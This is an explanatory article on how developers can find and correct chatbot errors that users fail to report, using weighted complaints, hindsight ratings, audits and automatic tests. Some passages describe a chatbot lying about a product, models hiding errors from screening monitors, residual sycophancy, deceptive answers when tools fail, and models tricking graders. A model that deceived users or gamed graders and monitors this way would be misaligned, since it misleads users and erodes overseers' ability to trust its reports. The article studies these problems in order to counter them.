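None of these experiments trained a model on real people's ratings of casual answers and then measured its errors on serious questions. A direct test would train two copies of the same model on ratings of quiz answers, each from a different group of raters, and tell only one group about the errors before they rated. If the copy trained on the uninformed group's ratings also made more mistakes about medicines, unnoticed errors in casual use would be harming people who had never accepted the risk.

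## How can developers correct for errors that users do not report?

A man in a pub and a woman with a fever may ask for the paracetamol limit in the same words, so to protect her, developers have to find errors that he would never report. They can give rare complaints more weight, ask for ratings later, check answers independently, or make errors easier to find.

### Giving rare complaints more weight

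Inverse-probability weighting counts each error users catch as one divided by the probability of catching it, to account for similar errors they missed. In the earlier example of 1,000 errors, users caught 36 of the 900 at low stakes (4%) and 48 of the 100 at high stakes (48%). Each low-stakes error they caught therefore counts as 1/0.04 = 25 errors, and each high-stakes one as 1/0.48 ≈ 2.1. The weighted totals are 36 × 25 = 900 and 48 × 2.1 ≈ 100, which match the true 90 to 10 split.

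*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) applied this correction to search engines. In its basic model, people click a result if they look at it and find it relevant, much as chatbot users catch an error if they check the answer and recognise the mistake. People look at the top of the page more than the bottom, so a click on the tenth result should count for more than a click on the first. In simulations, a ranking system trained on weighted clicks kept improving with more data, while one trained on raw clicks hardly improved. On a live search engine for scientific articles, the weighted system beat the hand-tuned ranking already in use.

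The method requires that people have some chance of seeing every relevant result, and that this chance depend only on things the search engine has recorded, such as the result's position on the page. A chatbot's log doesn't record the user's stakes, so they don't meet the second requirement.

Chatbot developers also have more trouble than search engine developers estimating the probabilities. Joachims and colleagues swapped the top result with a lower one in a small share of searches and compared how often people clicked the same result in each position. Moving the best article to seventh place does little harm, but a chatbot developer can't tell users that six grams is safe to measure how many notice the error. Anthropic planted its dangerous commands in a test with paid participants, who may catch errors at a different rate from people doing ordinary work.

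The developer could instead check a sample of answers and see what share of the errors users had reported. If users catch 4% of low-stakes errors and report a tenth of those, 1,000 errors produce about four complaints. At an error rate of 5%, the developer would have to check 20,000 answers to find 1,000 errors, and that check would measure the error rate far better than weighted complaints could. Recommender systems have a similar problem. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) calls setting appropriate probabilities a major challenge.

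Large weights also magnify chance variation. If users report each of n errors with probability x, the weighted count typically misses the true number by a proportion of

√((1 − x) / (n × x)).

For the 900 low-stakes errors, x is 0.4% and each report has a weight of 250, so the estimate is typically off by about 53%. A developer might receive two reports and estimate 500 errors, or six and estimate 1,500. With 900,000 errors, the estimate is typically off by less than 2%. A large company could therefore estimate the total well, but its estimates for questions that few people ask would still be poor. *Model-based Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) describes the same difficulty with rare search queries.

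Developers can reduce this noise by capping the weights. If each caught error counted for at most ten, low-stakes errors would make up 78% of the weighted total instead of 90%. Joachims and colleagues found that caps helped when data were scarce, and that weights that were too small did less damage than ones that were too large.

Weighting complaints cannot recover errors that nobody can detect, because those errors produce no complaints. Suppose half the low-stakes errors are obvious and users catch 8% of them, while the other half are so plausible that users catch none. The average catch rate is still 4%, and the weighted total is still 900. But all 36 caught errors are obvious ones, so a model trained on them would get no examples of the plausible ones.

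Training also needs examples of good answers, but many unreported answers are wrong. If a model errs in 5% of 18,000 low-stakes answers and users report 36 of the 900 errors, 4.8% of the unreported answers are wrong. *Non-Clicks Mean Irrelevant?* (2020) identifies this problem in search, where a system trained on weighted clicks is still biased against relevant pages that nobody clicked.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents ImplicitRM, a method intended to solve both problems for chatbots. It treats copying an answer as approval but doesn't treat silence as rejection. A silent user may have liked the answer without copying it, may have disliked it and would have copied a better one, or may have disliked it and never copies anything. ImplicitRM estimates the probability of each case and uses these estimates to train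 the reward model. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested it on three public datasets of ratings by simulating users who only sometimes acted on their preferences. The table shows how much of the variation in the true preferences each reward model explained (R²).

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as rejection | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| The same, with inverse weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
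| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Plain weighting helped little and made one result worse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to counting silence as rejection. ImplicitRM did much better, but it assumes that anyone who copies an answer likes it, and it is trained to predict what people like rather than what is true. Users may copy a wrong answer because they believe it, as the man in the pub would have copied "six grams". The copying rate is also the product of two unknowns: the share of users who liked the answer and the share of those who copied it. A rate of 10% could mean that half liked it and a fifth of those copied it, or that a fifth liked it and half of those copied it. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased only if its estimates of these probabilities are correct.

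### Asking for ratings after the outcome

Weighting complaints does not correct for a sincere thumbs-up given to a wrong answer. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to prevent such ratings by showing raters what happened after a conversation before they judge it. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate the outcomes because exposing real people to bad ones would be harmful.

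In ordinary feedback, people rate advice by the outcome they expect, and the chatbot's words influence that expectation. Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, the shop has none, and a chatbot falsely says that one model is 8K. The customer is 90% convinced and buys it. If a suitable set is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, the customer rates the advice at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An honest answer would have led to no purchase, which is worth 0, so the lie is rated higher. A rater who sees that the television isn't 8K gives the lie −1, which is below the honest answer's 0.

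The simulator doesn't have to be perfect. If it wrongly makes the television 8K with probability q, the lie scores an average of

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1,

which is below zero as long as q is less than 50%. The chatbot can't raise q by being more persuasive, because the simulator does not base the outcome on the conversation. This is the main theoretical advantage that Liang and colleagues claim for the method.

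One study trained small Llama models to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses, using 10,000 comparisons for each task. A larger Llama model played the customers and simulated the outcomes. When the customers rated the shopping chatbot immediately, their satisfaction rose during training, but the real benefit to them fell below zero. When they rated it after seeing the simulated outcomes, both satisfaction and benefit rose.

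Liang and colleagues then had 200 people make shopping decisions with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected ratings only at the end of the conversation would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots, even though one left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Hindsight training also helped outside shopping, raising a model's average score on a set of hallucination tests from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.43 after ordinary training.

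The shopping task suits this method unusually well because a table listed every product's features, which settled whether a purchase was suitable. A simulator has no such table when it predicts what will happen to someone who takes six grams of paracetamol. If it makes the same mistake as the chatbot, it will predict that the person feels fine, and the wrong answer will get a good rating. The ratings would still not reward the chatbot for becoming more persuasive, but nothing would correct its error.

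Simulations can also miss rare harms. If one in 1,000 people who hear "six grams" in a pub later acts on it, 100 simulated futures have less than a 10% chance of including such a case. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss complicated long-term effects. Collecting real ratings later would avoid the simulator's mistakes, but it works only if people discover the outcome, and the Claude users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still approved of the conversations.

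### Auditing a sample of answers

Developers can check a random sample of answers to find errors without relying on users to notice them. An error is equally likely to enter the sample whether the stakes for the user were low or high.

A developer can check relatively few answers when the models' error rates differ greatly. To have an 80% chance of telling Model A's 5% error rate from Model B's 20%, a developer needs about 75 checked answers from each. Careful human fact-checking cost $7.50 per claim in the project described earlier, so at six or seven claims per answer, these checks would cost less than $4,000 per model. But distinguishing 5% from 6% takes about 8,000 answers from each, or nearly $400,000 per model, so developers have a strong reason to use AI graders.

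OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an audit that does not rely on user reports. A language model with web access looked for major and minor factual errors in answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A chart of the results, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives the error rates for four models.

| Model | False claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
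|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

Both GPT-5 models were more accurate than the ones they replaced. The main version also made about a sixth fewer claims per answer than GPT-4o, which probably explains part of its improvement in the middle column.

The table's reliability depends on the grader. Human checkers agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims they assessed. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the humans did. This is encouraging, but overall agreement is a poor measure of a grader. If nine claims in ten are true, a grader that marks every claim true will agree with perfect human checkers 90% of the time without finding any errors.

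A better test would report how often the grader catches false claims (s) and how often it wrongly flags true ones (f). If the true error rate is e, the grader will report

s × e + f × (1 − e).

Suppose a checker catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. A model with a 10% error rate will appear to have a 12.5% rate. If the true rate falls to 1%, the measured rate falls only to about 5.8%, most of it false alarms, so a tenfold improvement looks like a twofold one. A developer who has used human checks to estimate how often the checker catches false claims and flags true ones can calculate the model's true error rate, but the result becomes very sensitive to the false-alarm rate as models improve.

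An imperfect grader can still rank two models correctly if it catches the same share of each model's errors. The grader in this example would need about 150 answers from each of Models A and B, rather than 75. But if it also mistook B's confidence for accuracy and caught only 20% of B's errors, it would report error rates of 8.8% for A and 8.0% for B. The audit would then rank the wrong model first, as the users' ratings did. Giving the grader web access makes this less likely, except for mistakes that most web pages repeat.

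Audits can also measure sycophancy, which users rarely report because they enjoy being agreed with. During early A/B tests of GPT-5's main version, OpenAI examined a random sample of real responses and found that sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had also scored responses for sycophancy during training and used the scores as a reward. If similar graders scored both the training responses and the audit sample, the model may have learned to avoid the flattery they recognised while keeping subtler kinds that the audit would also miss. Developers can guard against this by having people, or a grader not used in training, check some of the audit sample.

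OpenAI's more recent published tests are less like random audits. In May 2026, OpenAI warned that none of its three prompt sets for GPT-5.5 Instant showed how often errors occur in production. The hallucination section of its GPT-6 Astra report, published in September, covers only conversations that users flagged. Difficult prompts make differences between models easier to see, and the company may run other audits that it doesn't publish.

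Developers seem to have access to representative conversations that they could check for unreported errors. OpenAI, for example, estimated GPT-5.5's rates of disallowed content on de-identified conversations resembling real traffic. An audit of factual errors could use the same kind of sample, although checking a claim against evidence takes more work than recognising a forbidden topic.

### Deciding which answers to check

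A purely random sample contains few high-stakes conversations. If they make up 10% of use, 1,000 random checks include about 100 of them. At an error rate of 5%, the estimate for high-stakes use would have a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Checking 500 high-stakes and 500 low-stakes conversations instead would reduce this to 1.0 point.

To estimate the overall error rate from that sample, the developer has to weight the low-stakes half at 90% and the high-stakes half at 10%. The standard error of the overall rate rises only from 0.7 to 0.9 points. This is inverse-probability weighting again, but here the developer chose the sampling probabilities and so knows them exactly.

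Because the log doesn't record what a user stands to lose, the developer has to sample answers according to the harm an error could plausibly do. Both paracetamol questions would then go in the high-stakes half. This wastes some checks on questions asked to settle pub arguments, but it protects people who are ill and don't mention it.

If the aim is to find errors and fix them, the developer can do better than random checks within each group. Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, studies a process in which a cheap screen looks at K records and an expensive check follows up on B of them. Epistemic throughput is the greatest reduction in uncertainty that the process can achieve in a given period. If a share p of the records are worth checking, the share of checks that find something useful is at most about

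p + 0.59 × √(J × K / B).

J measures, in bits, how much information the screen provides about whether a record is worth checking. Suppose 5% of 100,000 answers contain errors and the developer can carry out 1,000 careful checks. Random checking would find about 50 errors. Even a very weak screen, with a J of 0.001 bits, could in principle raise that number to as many as 236.

How close a developer gets to this limit depends on how the screening scores are distributed. Large gains require a heavy tail, where a few answers have far more extreme scores than the rest. If the scores in this example followed two overlapping bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, checking the thousand most suspicious answers would find only about 75 errors. Screening a million answers instead would raise the theoretical limit to about 640 errors, but the developer would still find only about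 85. Beyond some point, a developer with such a screen would gain more from improving it than from running it on more conversations.

User complaints are probably a good way to choose which answers to check, since an answer that a user calls wrong is far more likely to contain an error than a typical answer. But a developer who checked only those answers would still be relying on users to notice errors. To find errors that nobody reported, developers could also check some answers that contradict themselves or on which two models disagree. Spending part of the budget on checking randomly chosen answers would show which errors these methods miss.

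*Epistemic Throughput* assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the screen. This would be false if developers trained a model to get low suspicion scores, since the model could learn to make its errors look ordinary. The formula also counts only informative records as useful finds. This fits a search for errors, but in a random audit a correct answer is informative too, because it helps establish the error rate.

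### Cheaper checks and automatic tests

Developers can also help users catch more errors themselves. In the maze experiments, highlighting the path helped more than a larger bonus did, and other incentives left many errors unnoticed. But for casual questions, a check has to be quick. The man in the pub gains a little over 2 pence from a check and values his time at 20 pence a minute, so he should check only if it takes less than seven seconds. A link that opens at the right passage may still be too slow. Quoting the leaflet in the answer might make checking quick enough, provided that the quotation is accurate.

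An easier complaint form helps only once users have found an error. In the earlier example, raising the share of caught errors that users report from 10% to 20% would double complaints from both groups, but the mix of low- and high-stakes errors in those complaints would stay the same.

Without any user feedback, a program can check whether code passes its tests or whether a mathematical answer is right, and developers can use the result as a reward in training. The reward then doesn't depend on how plausible the answer looks or how much anyone has at stake. Rewarding correctness worked in the experiments by Wen's team.

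Developers can also build tasks whose honest answer they already know. To train GPT-5, OpenAI disabled tools, left out images that questions referred to, and set impossible programming tasks. It rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. On related tests, the older o3 model gave a deceptive answer in 61% of cases when its browsing tools were broken and in 87% when an image was missing. GPT-5's thinking version did so in 11% and 9% of cases, respectively. This training targets the kind of hidden tool failure that occurred in the simulated booking experiment.

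Such rewards cover only what the test measures. The Copilot command that left an opening for attackers would have passed any test of whether the program worked. OpenAI also warns that models may learn to trick fallible graders, since doing so earns a high reward.

Many requests have no single correct answer to test against. For example, no program can determine whether someone should resign tonight or whether a condolence letter is kind enough. Technical help, which includes many of the tasks that are easiest to test, is only a small part of consumer ChatGPT use.

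For some open-ended tasks, developers write rubrics, which list the points a good answer should contain, and have a model grade answers against them. Rubrics can also reward the wrong thing. OpenAI notes that longer answers to health questions have more chances to satisfy a rubric, even if the extra text doesn't help the reader. On HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' uses of AI, OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. This lowered GPT-6 Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7, because its answers averaged 3,185 characters.

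### Which link each remedy repairs

The remedies act on different links in the chain from stakes to training.

| Remedy | Link that it repairs or avoids | Errors that it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quicker ways to check | Stakes to checking | Those for which even a few seconds' effort is too much |
| Feedback after the outcome | Checking to noticing, because the outcome reveals the error | Those with no visible result, or that the simulator repeats |
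| Easier complaint forms | Noticing to reporting | Those that nobody noticed |
| Reweighting | Reports to training | Those with no chance of a report |
| Independent audits | The first three, which it avoids | Those that the grader also misses |
| Automatic tests | All four, which it avoids | Those outside the test, or in tasks that have none |

Audits are the best place to start, partly because they make other remedies more reliable. Reweighting requires catch rates, which an audit can estimate for large groups of users. Developers also need auditors to compare a hindsight simulator's predictions with the facts and to look for errors that automatic tests miss.

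An audit changes nothing, however, if the developer lets users' approval outweigh it, as OpenAI did with expert testers' doubts about the flattering GPT-4o. One way to set the balance openly is to score each model as

approval − w × audited error rate.

Model B led Model A by four percentage points in approval but made 15 more errors per hundred answers. If w is the number of approval points a developer would give up to remove one error per hundred answers, A wins when w is greater than 4/15, or about 0.27. Meta's team instead limits the influence of thumbs ratings by using them only to help rank candidate responses. Neither approach determines how large w should be. It could reasonably be close to zero for quiz questions but should be far higher for questions about drug doses, so using a single w for all traffic would repeat the mistake of averaging casual and serious use together.
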